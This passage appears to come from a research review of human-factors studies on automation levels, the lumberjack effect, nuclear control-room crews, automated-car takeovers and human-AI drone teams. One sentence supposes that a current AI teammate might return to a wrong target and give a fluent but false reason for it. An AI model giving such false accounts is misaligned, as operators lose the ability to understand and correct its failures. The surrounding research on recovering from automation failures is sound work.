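The benefit of more automation for routine performance is well supported (p < .001), but the harm when automation fails is less certain. Nine experiments measured return-to-manual performance. It fell with more automation in five, was essentially unrelated to automation in three and rose in one. The average of −.34 is significant at p = .03 in a one-tailed test, which tests only for harm. Using a one-tailed test is defensible because the researchers had predicted harm in advance. A two-tailed test, which also tests for benefit, gives a p-value of about .06.

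An average tau near zero can also hide a pattern. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), 30 people used many levels of automation in a dynamic control task. The meta-analysis gives the experiment's return-to-manual result a tau of +.03, but Manzey and colleagues cite it as evidence that people struggle particularly after using automation that carries out actions. Both can be right, because tau only measures a steady rise or fall across the whole scale.

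Onnasch and colleagues' return-to-manual figure includes only complete breakdowns, after which people did the task by hand, so it covers a narrower set of failures than the name "lumberjack effect" might suggest. They counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness. Sarter and Schroeder's study of pilots provides some of the clearest evidence of harm from more automation, but its results contribute only to the average for routine performance. None of these figures measures recovery when a machine keeps acting wrongly while people try to stop it.

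Most participants were students. Three of the experiments used experts in realistic simulations, and Onnasch and colleagues saw no sign that expertise changed the pattern, though three experiments were unlikely to reveal such an effect. They also found no clear effect of the number of tasks people had to do or the design of the displays, but warned that their analysis had little power to detect one.

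### Whether harm begins when machines choose actions

Onnasch and colleagues suspected that the harm increases sharply when automation goes from analysing information to choosing actions, because people who no longer choose lose track of the task. Six of the 18 experiments compared systems on either side of that boundary. In those six, the average tau for return-to-manual performance was −.90, compared with −.34 overall. The researchers therefore recommended that people keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery from a breakdown is a serious concern.

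The −.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, because the other four did not measure return-to-manual performance. Manzey and colleagues' comparison of three aids had a tau of −.82, and a 2011 experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had a tau of −1. Their average is −.91, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. The same three researchers ran both experiments with the same space-capsule simulation, and two of them also wrote the meta-analysis. This doesn't make the results wrong, but no other laboratory or task supports the number.

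The 2011 experiment tested the effects of sleep loss. Thirty-two engineering students used either the aid that only diagnosed faults or the one that also acted once they confirmed. Each student worked one session during the day and another starting at 4 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. When the aids were removed, students who had used the acting aid were noticeably slower to identify faults at night than during the day, while those who had used the diagnosis-only aid were not. The evidence for this difference was borderline (p = .05), and it was weaker still for control of the oxygen. With only two conditions, however, the ranking method could record the result only as a tie or as the most extreme value.

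Neither experiment found the boundary where Onnasch and colleagues drew it. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, one aid recommended actions but left people to carry them out, and its users recovered from the breakdown as well as users of the diagnosis-only aid. Recovery was worse only when the aid also carried out the actions. The sleep experiment had no recommending aid, so it can't separate the effect of an aid choosing actions from the effect of it carrying them out. If the generation effect were the main cause, the students who received ready-made recommendations should have had trouble recovering too.

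The two experiments also account for much of the overall result. Without them, the average tau for return-to-manual performance falls from −.34 to −.17 and is no longer distinguishable from zero. The remaining seven experiments are too few to show that the effect is absent elsewhere, but Onnasch and colleagues' description of the lumberjack hypothesis as confirmed "fairly conclusively" looks too strong for its claim about automation failures.

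The evidence for a boundary at carrying out actions is stronger, but still thin. Manzey and colleagues interpret Endsley and Kaber's results as consistent with it. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) is also consistent with it. In that study, a computer either only found and identified targets for a pilot or also controlled the release of weapons. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release, but this measures their alertness rather than how well they recovered from a failure.

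When an AI gives wrong advice, the evidence suggests that automating the choice of action is what impairs recovery. Wrong recommendations hurt the performance of Sarter and Schroeder's pilots and Rovira and colleagues' participants more than wrong information did, even though people still carried out the actions themselves. The kind of automation that most impairs recovery may therefore depend on the failure. Operators need practice at acting if they must take over after a breakdown, but rejecting bad advice requires their own view of what to do. In the drone team, moving from advice to consent would mainly threaten the navigator's ability to fly, while an AI that recommends a single route could already make wrong turns harder to catch.

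### When the simpler automation fails

The experiments so far mostly compare one system with another, but workplaces often use several layers of automation together. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) tested such a combination at the University of Western Australia in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*. In a simulated air traffic control task, 192 participants had to keep aircraft from coming too close to each other.

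The lower degree of automation highlighted pairs of aircraft that were in conflict or would narrowly miss each other, and participants resolved the conflicts themselves. The higher degree resolved conflicts for them. Some participants used one degree of automation and others used both. The automation failed only once for each participant, so every result concerns a first failure. The sample was far larger than in most earlier experiments.

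The researchers compared three groups with participants who had only the higher automation and saw it fail:

| Automation provided | What failed | Change in the share of participants who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting and automatic resolution | Automatic resolution only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and automatic resolution | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |

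When highlighting kept working, it drew attention to the conflict that the higher automation had failed to resolve. Participants with both systems missed that failure less often than those with automatic resolution alone, and noticed it 23.6 seconds sooner.

The last row is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the lumberjack effect. The participants with the least automation were by far the most likely to miss its failure, although they still resolved every conflict by hand. Bowden and colleagues conclude that people had come to rely on the highlighting to know where to look. A missing highlight is a silent failure, with nothing to warn the operator. Being active in a task evidently doesn't keep people in the loop if the automation controls which parts of the task they see.

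This is compatible with the evidence about taking over. The study by Griffiths and colleagues, from the same laboratory, found that people resolved a missed conflict faster with the lower degree of automation. Detection and return-to-manual performance can change in different directions as the degree of automation increases, and the kind of information a failure removes may matter more than the system's rank on the automation scale. An aid that directs attention is at the bottom of that scale, but its failure removes the cue that would have prompted the operator to start recovering.

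Whether to add highlighting to a more automated system then depends on how often the two fail together. Let *p* be the share of the higher automation's failures in which the highlighting fails too. Using the differences from this experiment, the change in missed failures, in percentage points, is:

15*p* − 8(1 − *p*) = 23*p* − 8

Highlighting reduces missed failures when *p* is below 8 ÷ 23, or about 35%. If the systems fail together in 10% of cases, the share of failures people miss falls by 5.7 percentage points; at 60%, it rises by 5.8 points. The exact threshold is uncertain because it comes from one experiment, and it doesn't account for how much sooner people notice failures when the highlighting works.

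Designers can influence *p* by giving the two systems separate sources of information. If the drone's map marks the destination using the same faulty entry that sent the AI pilot to the dam, the navigator will see a mark that appears to confirm the wrong target. If the map used the team's original list instead, it could mark the bridge, and the navigator could see the mismatch before the drone turned.

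## Tests with control-room crews and drivers

Most of the evidence for the lumberjack effect came from students with a few hours of practice. Jamieson and Skraaning report in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments Onnasch and colleagues combined used non-students. One of these had military personnel do a task outside their own field. Only one of the four, Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 study of air traffic controllers, contributed a figure for return-to-manual performance, and it was zero, meaning no significant difference.

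Professional operators might cope better than students because they have years of practice and can draw on alarms, written procedures and colleagues. But they may also have learned over those years that the automation hardly ever fails.

### An experiment with licensed nuclear crews

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant and its control room. They used data from the Halden laboratory in Norway, collected in a 2002 experiment that was not designed to test the effect.

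The automation was a computerised procedure system. Reactor crews follow written procedures, and such a system can display the steps, check whether the plant is ready for the next one, and carry out steps. Eight three-person crews worked at four levels, one manual and three with increasing automation.

Skraaning and Jamieson later described the task in more detail. Each scenario began with a routine test of about half an hour, in which the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves in the plant's pressure relief system. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The automation couldn't continue because the plant didn't meet the conditions for the next step. The crew could fix this by closing a "block valve" coupled to the stuck relief valve. Later in the scenario, a new fault, such as a leak, and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the pressure relief system back into use.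 Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to limit the loss of coolant.

| Measure | Lumberjack prediction as automation increases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Slower | No significant effect |
| Task performance | Worse | No significant effect |
| Workload | Lower | No significant effect |
| Situation awareness | Lower | Higher |
| Operators' own ratings of being out of the loop | No formal prediction | More difficulty |

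Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Jamieson and Skraaning had described an earlier experiment of the same kind in a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. They reported that automated procedures made routine work more efficient in a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, but that the level of automation had no effect on performance after failures, situation awareness or workload. This adds little to the case, because the published statistics imply at most 13 participants. Most were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone and were free to ignore the procedure system.

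In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, student novices ran a simulated nuclear procedure both with a system that required their consent and under "management by exception", in which the automation mostly proceeded by itself. Under management by exception, they reported more time pressure (28.1 against 19.1) but responded about 2.4 seconds faster to a second task. Their overall workload did not differ significantly, so the automation may have freed some attention without making the work feel easier. The experiment did not test recovery.

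### Whether the automation failed

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, a group that included three of the four researchers behind the 2014 meta-analysis, objected that the nuclear experiment had tested a valve failure rather than an automation failure. In a proper test, they argued, the procedure system would have stopped working, suggested a wrong step or failed to report a critical condition. More automation might well help a crew deal with a fault elsewhere if the automation itself keeps working.

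In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson replied that this definition is too narrow. It would exclude some of the best-known automation accidents, such as Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, in which a sensor gave the automation a wrong reading and the automation responded as designed.

Endsley defended the lumberjack effect in a 2024 response but agreed with Skraaning and Jamieson on this point, accepting that the valve fault was representative of many automation failures. That seems right from the operators' perspective, because they lost the automation's help even though the automation itself was not at fault. Still, the dispute shows how hard the event is to classify. In their 2018 table, Jamieson and Skraaning themselves put this experiment's performance result under routine performance, but two years later they treated it as performance after a failure.

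The objection still holds in a narrower form. The automation stopped because of a fault that the crew could find in the plant, and it did not recommend or carry out a wrong step. The result therefore applies to breakdowns and is of little use to designers concerned with an AI teammate that keeps acting wrongly.

### How much the missing effect can show

An experiment with eight crews can easily miss a real effect. By a standard power calculation, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two levels only if the average change is about 1.2 times as large as the spread of changes from crew to crew. Wickens and colleagues argued that anyone who claims there is no effect must show that the experiment could have found one.

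Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) with a larger analysis that added data from two more scenarios. The level of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They estimated the analysis's power at 0.94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of whatever size they assumed, so it could have missed a smaller one. The larger analysis does address the criticism that the original result was due only to too few measurements.

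Endsley also pointed to trends in other small studies. Metzger and Parasuraman's 20 controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid (p = .14), and the trend in a 2007 experiment with three people per condition was against high automation (p = .07). Jamieson and Skraaning had counted both as failures to find the effect. Results like these are common when there is a modest effect but also fairly common when there is none, so they don't firmly support either interpretation.

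Endsley's objection that every scenario contained a stuck valve, so the crews were unlikely to be surprised after the first one, is harder to answer. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the solution was far from obvious. Some crews never found the block valve, and others found it late or didn't think of it again when the circumstances changed. This shows that the task stayed difficult, but the crews could still have expected the fault. Each scenario also let the crew see the stuck valve during the routine test, before the emergency began, so the results are weak evidence of how a crew handles its first failure.

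The finding that situation awareness rose with automation is the weakest part of the study. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight plant readings had been, and the researchers scored whether those ratings agreed with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that people questioned afterward may report what they have worked out since the emergency. Skraaning and Jamieson defended the questionnaire as less intrusive than stopping the simulator to ask questions, and noted that nobody has fully validated any awareness measure for this kind of work. Both points are fair, but ratings of importance still don't measure what operators knew when the valve stuck.

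The statistical evidence is also weaker than the headline result suggests. Jamieson and Skraaning reported a p-value of .05 for the overall comparison of the four levels, and their stronger result (p = .01) came from a test for a steady rise. In another nuclear experiment, which compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures, awareness fell as automation increased, even though performance improved.

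The operators' ratings moved in the opposite direction from their performance. With more automation, they reported worse cooperation with it and more trouble from being out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more weight, while Skraaning and Jamieson suggested that unfamiliarity with the automation or dislike of it could explain them. The ratings can't show that recovery got worse, since the performance measures showed no such change. But they are a reason for designers to test further, because licensed operators may notice a risk that four scenarios didn't expose.

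The remaining criticism, that the study did not measure routine performance, matters less here. Without that measure, we can't tell whether more automation had a benefit to weigh against any harm to recovery, but we can still test the prediction that recovery gets worse.

Endsley's broader defence was that the lumberjack effect is a tendency, so a few studies that fail to find it don't refute it. That is correct, but neither this argument nor Endsley's accident records show how strong the tendency is among professionals. For now, the nuclear evidence counts against a large effect when a trained crew deals with a recurring fault that stops the automation. It doesn't show what happens when the automation misleads the crew.

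### Searching for crews who were out of the loop

The same researchers had also looked for the problem directly. In a 2009 experiment at Halden, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power and did the basic monitoring. The operators, who had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, helped when something failed. The researchers expected to find many moments when a crew had lost track.

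Jamieson and Skraaning filtered the records in stages. They looked for unusually low scores on awareness and performance, and for moments when an expert observer had pressed a button to mark a crew as out of the loop. They also used video, simulator logs and interviews. This left 17 cases in which the crew was probably out of the loop and 127 in which it seemed to be in the loop. Experts then examined the 17 one by one, and the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

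This evidence is useful because the operators had an unusually passive job and had not been told which moments would count. However, the experiment did not vary the level of automation, so there was no less automated group for comparison. The search also relied on visible signs, so the scores could miss a crew that lost track of the situation for ten minutes while nothing went wrong and caught up before the next fault.

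In an older Halden study, from 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer designed six realistic scenarios and classed each as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce these classes from simulator records of how often and how long automatic controllers, protections and programs had been active, and how often people had taken over from them by hand. They could get almost any classification, depending on the formula they used. A plant has hundreds of automatic devices doing different things at once, so "more automated" may have no single meaning for the plant as a whole. Researchers can still compare versions of one component, as they did with the procedure system, but the results won't necessarily hold for the whole control room.

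### Taking over an automated car

A reactor crew may have minutes to sort out a fault, while a driver often has seconds. Driving is the field in which researchers have most often measured how long people need to regain control.

In a typical takeover experiment, a participant sits in a simulator while the car drives itself. The car then approaches something it can't handle, such as a broken-down vehicle in its lane, and sounds a request to intervene. Takeover time usually runs from that request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The time budget is how long the driver has between the request and the moment the car would reach the hazard:

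time left to manoeuvre = time budget − takeover time

At 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres every second, so with a time budget of 7 seconds the hazard is 210 metres away when the alarm sounds. A driver who takes over after 3 seconds has 4 seconds and 120 metres left to slow down or change lanes.

The level of automation determines what the driver may do before the alarm. The engineering body SAE International ranks driving automation from Level 0 (manual) to Level 5 (fully automated). A Level 2 car can steer and control its speed in some conditions, but the driver must always watch the road and be ready to step in. A Level 3 car does all the driving within set limits, so its user can read or answer messages but must take over when the car signals.

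Level 2 and Level 3 cars both steer and brake automatically, so they differ mainly in whether the driver has to notice problems. A Level 2 driver must do so, and may get no warning. A Level 3 car sounds an alarm, at least when it detects that it has reached its limit. A takeover time measured from that alarm therefore leaves out the time taken to notice the problem, and it can't predict how long a Level 2 driver would take to see that the car was drifting out of its lane.

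The failures used in driving experiments are also rather similar. In a 2024 review of vehicle automation studies, Kanaan and Donmez found only two that used systemic failures, such as a bad sensor giving the automation wrong data.

### What lengthens a takeover

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues combined studies of Level 2 and Level 3 automation. *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance* (Shi and Bengler, 2022) summarises their results as showing that takeover time depends on the urgency of the situation, on whether the driver sees, hears or feels the alarm, on what the driver was doing, and on experience with earlier takeovers. Because experience affects takeover time, a driver's response to the first alarm is the most informative here too.

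Shi and Bengler looked only at Level 3 and asked which features of an activity slow drivers' takeovers. They expressed each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two average times divided by the standard deviation of individual times. A d of 0.5 means that one average is half a standard deviation longer than the other. The last column below converts d into a comparison between drivers, assuming for simplicity that takeover times follow a bell curve.

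| Comparison | Studies | d | The average driver in the slower condition takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing another activity, compared with monitoring | 12 | 0.66 | 75% of drivers in the faster one |
| Having to put something down, compared with free hands | 11 | 0.63 | 73% |
| Visual activity, compared with non-visual | 9 | 0.33 | 63% |
| Activity that uses different mental processes from driving, compared with a more similar one | 22 | 0.10 | 54% |

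If individual takeover times have a standard deviation of 1 second, a driver who is doing something else takes about 0.66 seconds longer to take over, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 20 metres. That delay is about a third of the time available when the driver has 2 seconds to take over, but less than a tenth when the driver has 7.

The visual effect in the table is over three times as large as the effect of similarity, which suggests that how quickly people respond depends more on where they are looking than on how closely their activity resembles driving. For example, listening to music is less like driving than playing Tetris, which uses some of the same visual and spatial abilities, but someone listening to music can already be looking at the traffic when the alarm sounds.

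These studies support part of the out-of-the-loop theory, since people who have stopped following the road take longer to return to it. They don't show how recovery changes from one level of autonomy to the next, because the car's level stays the same in these comparisons and only the driver's activity varies. Shi and Bengler note that most people want automated driving in order to do something else, so takeover times from drivers who were told to monitor will be too short to represent ordinary use.

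### Attention in partly automated cars

Level 2 drivers are supposed to keep watching the road, and researchers have tested whether they do. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies that compared Level 2 with manual driving, with 1,482 participants in total.

Drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on, by about half a standard deviation (0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.73). Some of those glances went to the instrument panel, where a driver may be checking on the automation. But drivers also looked more at other places off the road, so monitoring the panel doesn't explain the whole increase.

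Mental workload hardly differed between the two kinds of driving (0.04, interval −0.08 to 0.15), which suggests that supervising the car takes about as much effort as driving it. However, drivers rated manual driving as more demanding in studies that gave them a second task in both conditions.

The results on side activities differ between simulators and real roads. In simulators, drivers did considerably more of them with the automation on (0.76), but that figure comes from only three groups of participants. On real roads, the difference across seven groups was small and not significant (0.11). Drivers may take more risks in a simulator because they are in no physical danger. On the road, an experimenter was usually in the car, which Vasta and Biondi acknowledge may limit how well the results apply to ordinary driving. They also found signs that journals had favoured positive results on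 side activities and workload, but not on glances, which makes the glance result the most dependable of the three.

Experience also seems to matter. In a 2018 road study by Solís-Marcos and colleagues, drivers used to Level 2 automation spent more time looking at an additional task when the automation was on. In 2016, Naujoks and colleagues found that experienced users did more side activities with the automation than without it, although drivers as a whole did not. Experiments with new users may therefore underestimate how inattentive drivers become after a year of ownership.

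Drivers did give some of the freed attention to the road. In He and colleagues' experiment with 32 drivers, those using Level 2 automation spent longer than manual drivers looking at cues about what the traffic would do next, but also longer looking at a side task. This slightly supports the argument that autonomy gives people time to study the situation, though these drivers didn't use all of that time to do so.

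Vasta and Biondi excluded studies that covered only takeovers, so their results concern attention before a failure, not recovery from it. A driver who looks away more often is more likely to be looking away when the car makes a mistake. The added risk depends on how long each glance lasts and how quickly the mistake becomes dangerous.

### Quick reactions and good recoveries

A fast takeover can still be unsafe. Suppose a driver who has been reading hears the alarm, grabs the wheel after 1.5 seconds and swerves into a lane with a motorcycle in it. Another driver checks the mirror, sees the motorcycle and starts braking after 3 seconds. The second driver recovers better despite taking longer. To detect this, researchers also need to measure things such as how close the car came to other vehicles, how sharply it braked or turned, and whether it hit anything.

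Shi and Bengler warn readers not to draw conclusions about takeover quality from their results, because they analysed only time. They add that many studies report reaction times without systematically measuring takeover performance.

Faster reactions can indicate a more dangerous situation, since people tend to hurry when a hazard is close. For example, if drivers who have 7 seconds before they reach a hazard take over after 3 seconds on average, and drivers who have 4 seconds take over after 2, the second group reacts faster but has only 2 seconds left to manoeuvre, compared with 4 for the first. Ranking the two conditions by takeover time would rate the more dangerous one as better.

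The difference also affects what designers choose to improve. Having to put something down is among the strongest influences on takeover time, so a tablet holder should shorten that time. The driver would reach the wheel sooner but know no more about the traffic. An earlier alarm, or a few seconds to look around before the car hands over the steering, could do more to improve the quality of the recovery.

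## Experiments in which an AI teammate fails

In most laboratory experiments, the person who notices a failure also has the readings to understand it and the controls to respond. A team with an AI member may divide these abilities among its members. For example, if an AI pilot flies to a dam that isn't the target, the photographer sees the dam first, the navigator has the target list that would explain the mistake, and only the AI pilot can steer. The team can recover only by talking, which uses some of the time left to prevent the harm.

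An experiment on how an AI teammate's autonomy affects operators' ability to recover from its failures would vary the AI's level of autonomy and insert the same failure at each level. Researchers have mostly done one or the other, either inserting failures while keeping autonomy constant or varying autonomy without planning any failures.

### An AI pilot that misunderstands

Researchers at Arizona State University introduced failures while keeping the AI teammate's autonomy constant. They recruited 22 pairs of people to fly a simulated reconnaissance drone with a pilot. The pairs were told that the pilot was an AI, but it was an experimenter in another room following a script. The navigator had the map and the flight limits for each target, the photographer had the camera, and the pilot had the controls. The three teammates could communicate only by text chat, and they had to share what they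 knew to get a good photograph.

Each team flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions, one to two weeks apart. The first mission had no failures. Each of the other nine had one display failure and one AI pilot failure, and the team had limited time to overcome each.

| Failure | What went wrong | What solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Display 1 | The photographer's screen stopped showing the drone's status | The photographer got the information from the pilot |
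| Display 2 | The pilot's screen stopped showing altitude and airspeed | The photographer, who could still see them, told the pilot |
| Display 3 | The pilot also lost the time, distance and bearing to the target | The photographer and the navigator both supplied information |
| AI pilot 1 | The pilot kept asking a question that a teammate had already answered | The teammate sent information about the next target |
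| AI pilot 2 | The pilot flew on before the photographer could take the picture | Someone noticed and ordered the pilot back |
| AI pilot 3 | The pilot misunderstood a message and, for example, set the altitude for the wrong target | The navigator or photographer sent the correct information again |

Teams could work around a failed display. They could not take the controls from a failed AI pilot or switch it off, so they could correct it only by sending it more messages. The last failure in the table is the most similar to that of the AI pilot that confuses a bridge with a dam.

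Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, counted the failures that teams overcame, sorting 19 of the 22 teams into three groups by performance. High-performing teams overcame an average of 1.8 failures per mission, middle teams 1.43 and low-performing teams 1.15. Since most missions contained two failures, these averages correspond to roughly 90%, 70% and 57% of failures. The counts combine both kinds of failure, so they don't show whether teams recovered less often when the AI itself was at fault. Cooke's account of a similar drone experiment suggests that they did, because many teams in it gave up on the AI and flew on without a photograph.

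The middle teams did not differ significantly from the high-performing teams in failures overcome, but their overall mission scores were much lower (303 against 381 out of a possible 1,000) and close to those of the low-performing teams. The mission score also reflects missed targets and time spent with warnings or alarms active. Lematta suggests that the middle teams kept up their work at individual targets in a way that hurt the mission as a whole.

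### Volunteering information

The Arizona State researchers later analysed the chat messages of all 22 teams. They separated messages that volunteered information, such as status updates, suggestions and plans, from messages that asked for it. The table gives the number of volunteered messages per minute.

| Teams | No failure | Display failure | AI pilot failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performing (8 teams) | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
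| Medium-performing (7 teams) | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Low-performing (7 teams) | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |

All three groups volunteered information more often when something failed. The high-performing teams did so 28% more often when the AI failed than when a display failed, while the low-performing teams' rate hardly changed. The groups did not differ in how many messages they sent overall, so the high-performing teams were not just more talkative.

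Requests for information followed performance less closely. During AI failures, high-performing teams made the most requests (1.63 per minute), but low-performing teams made slightly more than medium-performing ones (1.39 versus 1.26). The researchers had expected good teams to ask less as they learned to anticipate each other's needs. The failures themselves may have caused part of the increase in requests, because the coding included the pilot's own messages and in one failure the pilot kept repeating a question.

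These figures don't show that volunteering information causes recovery. The researchers grouped teams by how many failures they overcame, so the high-performing group was bound to contain teams that recovered well. Resending information was also the remedy for two of the three AI failures, so some of the extra messages were the recovery itself. A low-performing team that learned to send more updates might still send the wrong ones.

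Lematta's analysis gives some reason to doubt that trying more things helps. Lematta counted messages that were new for a team in content, sender or recipient, leaving out routine exchanges about targets. High-performing teams sent an average of 45.6 such messages, low-performing teams 36.5 and medium-performing teams 22.5. Only the difference between high- and medium-performing teams was significant, and only at a lenient threshold of .10 (p = .053). Low-performing teams seem to have experimented a good deal without finding what worked.

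Teams volunteered more information as the missions went on, with a dip after the break between sessions. They also volunteered more during the more severe AI failures, but this is harder to interpret because teams usually had more practice by the time they met the most severe failure. According to Lematta's schedule, the mildest failure came in missions 2 and 6 and the most severe in missions 4, 8 and 10.

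Each team faced 18 planned failures and a simulated cyber-attack that made the pilot fly into enemy territory, so the success rates probably overstate how well a team would handle its first failure.

Working with an AI teammate may also weaken the communication habits that teams need to recover from failures. Lematta describes an earlier experiment by McNeese and colleagues in which teams with a synthetic pilot tended to request information instead of volunteering it. The pilot did not anticipate its teammates' needs, and they seemed to adopt the same behavior. A navigator who stops volunteering updates because the AI never does may also fail to tell the photographer that the drone has turned north.

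### What a scripted AI can show

A hidden experimenter can make the same mistake at the same target for every team, which a real AI can't be relied on to do. This lets researchers attribute differences in recovery to the teams. They can also study a failure before anyone has built a system that produces it. In the Arizona State experiment, the script imitated the abilities of a synthetic pilot that had already worked in the same simulator.

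The weakness is that the experimenters also scripted the recovery, so the pilot corrected its altitude when a teammate sent the right one again. The experiment measured whether people found the right message and kept sending it, but not whether a real AI would have followed it. A current system might accept the correction and return to the wrong target a minute later. It might also give a fluent but false reason for being there, which would make the failure harder to understand.

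Current systems could also be easier to correct. The scripted pilot had a limited stock of phrases and did not confirm that it had understood a message. Systems built on large language models can handle much freer wording, and a navigator could ask one to repeat the target and explain its choice. The result most likely to apply to current systems is that people must combine information from different roles to correct an AI that has misunderstood them. The success rates are specific to this script and are weak evidence of how often teams would recover from a modern agent's failures.

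Believing that a teammate is an AI can change how people behave. Lematta cites a 2018 study by Demir and Cooke in which the third teammate was always human, but the researchers told some teams that it was synthetic. Those teams reported less workload, made more suggestions and liked the pilot more. A Wizard of Oz experiment captures this effect as long as participants believe the teammate is an AI.

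### Autopilots that do more of the flying

In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues used working software instead of a hidden experimenter and varied how much the software did. In a simulated aircraft cabin at Georgia Tech, 28 participants identified ships along a coast while an automated pilot flew. Enemy ships damaged the aircraft if it came within weapons range.

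The "Waypoint" pilot flew a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to redirect it around enemy ships. The "Collision Avoidance" pilot steered around them by itself, although the participant could still redirect it. Both acted without asking, so the experiment compared two fully autonomous pilots, one of which also avoided enemy ships, rather than advisory, consent and veto systems.

The aircraft suffered hardly any damage under either pilot when there were few ships. With many ships, damage rose under the Waypoint pilot but usually stayed low under Collision Avoidance, though missions took longer. The more autonomous pilot therefore did better in routine work, and it helped most when the participant was busiest.

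Awareness showed the opposite pattern. After each run, participants answered a question about the situation, such as how many enemy ships had appeared. When there were many ships, 70.3% passed after flying with the Waypoint pilot and 44.4% after flying with Collision Avoidance, a gap of about seven people. But the questions differed between conditions, so part of the gap could come from one question being harder. For example, one question from the busy Waypoint run was how many red targets there were, while one from the busy Collision Avoidance run was which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships.

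The researchers had not planned any failures, but the Collision Avoidance pilot sometimes failed anyway. At each moment, its software solved this problem:

minimise ‖u − û‖² subject to ḣᵢ ≥ −αᵢ(hᵢ) for every enemy ship i

Here û is the steering command the pilot would otherwise give, and u is the command it actually gives. hᵢ is positive while the aircraft is outside ship i's danger zone (its weapons range) and zero at the edge, and ḣᵢ is its rate of change. αᵢ is zero at the edge, so the aircraft must slow its approach as it nears a danger zone and may not enter it. The software picks the permitted command closest to the original one. If several danger zones overlap or close in on the aircraft, there may be no command that satisfies every condition.

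When that happened, the pilot gave no warning and kept flying towards the enemy ship. Most laboratory experiments leave out this kind of silent failure, in which the AI keeps acting. Participants could have prevented the damage by redirecting the aircraft, as they routinely did with the Waypoint pilot, but some did not. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the control screen just as much with either pilot, so there was no sign that they had simply turned away.

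These failures also complicate the claim that the more autonomous pilot was more predictable. Agbeyibor and colleagues based that claim on the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the scores. With many ships, it was 0.057 for Collision Avoidance and 0.163 for Waypoint, on a scale from 0 to 1. The range excludes the worst quarter of the scores, where a few badly missed failures would appear. The published plot of damage for the Collision Avoidance runs with many ships shows five outliers that the researchers trace to software failures, and omits five other scores that were even further from the rest.

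The result resembles the lumberjack effect, but the experiment didn't test for that effect. Only one of the two pilots could fail in this way, and the researchers did not report what share of the failures participants caught. In a proper comparison, the Waypoint pilot would also have failed, for example by ignoring an instruction to turn.

### Robots that free a person's attention

Schlafly, Prabhakar and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative robots can augment human cognition in regret-sensitive tasks*, also varied autonomy but did not introduce any failures. Their 25 participants, all experienced video game players, collected treasure in a virtual city while adversaries hunted them. Three drones searched the streets and marked possible adversaries on a small map.

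Each person played without drones and with drones under four kinds of control. In the least autonomous mode, the person drew a path for each drone, and redirecting all three drones took 12 actions. In the next mode, the person shaded areas of interest, which took three actions, and the drones divided the search among themselves. Under shared control, the drones combined the person's shaded areas with their own choices. Under full autonomy, the drones accepted no instructions.

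The researchers scored each turn a player took against a computer's estimate of the best turn:

regret = expected reward of the best turn − expected reward of the chosen turn

The computer looked six intersections ahead using only information available to the player, so a player with poor information could still score well by using it sensibly. As the drones became more autonomous, regret fell and the interval between players' heartbeats grew longer (both p < .001). The researchers interpret the longer interval as a sign of spare mental capacity. Tapping a tablet less could also slow the heart a little, so the better decisions are more convincing evidence.

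This is some of the clearest support for the argument that autonomy frees attention for other work. The players used that attention to make better decisions about their own routes. But nobody tested whether they would have noticed a drone marking an adversary on the wrong street. The regret measure could even miss such a failure, because a player who sensibly followed false information would still get a good score.

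Better decisions also did not always produce better results. Only shared control raised game scores above those of players without drones (p = .031), and this evidence is modest because the researchers made four such comparisons. Full autonomy did not measurably change scores (p = .97). Schlafly and colleagues note that players could not tell fully autonomous drones where they needed coverage. If those drones had searched the wrong district, players could not have corrected them either, even with attention to spare.

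All four modes stayed fixed during a round, whereas *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also considers an AI whose autonomy adapts to the situation.

### When an AI feels like a teammate

More autonomy doesn't necessarily make a system feel more like a teammate. In *Is it me or is it us* (Müller, Graf and colleagues, 2025), 94 people worked with an agent that had no, partial or high autonomy. They rated how much they and the agent depended on each other, whether the agent had a unique role, whether it seemed like a team member or a tool, and how much they identified with the team. All four ratings were higher with partial autonomy than with none.

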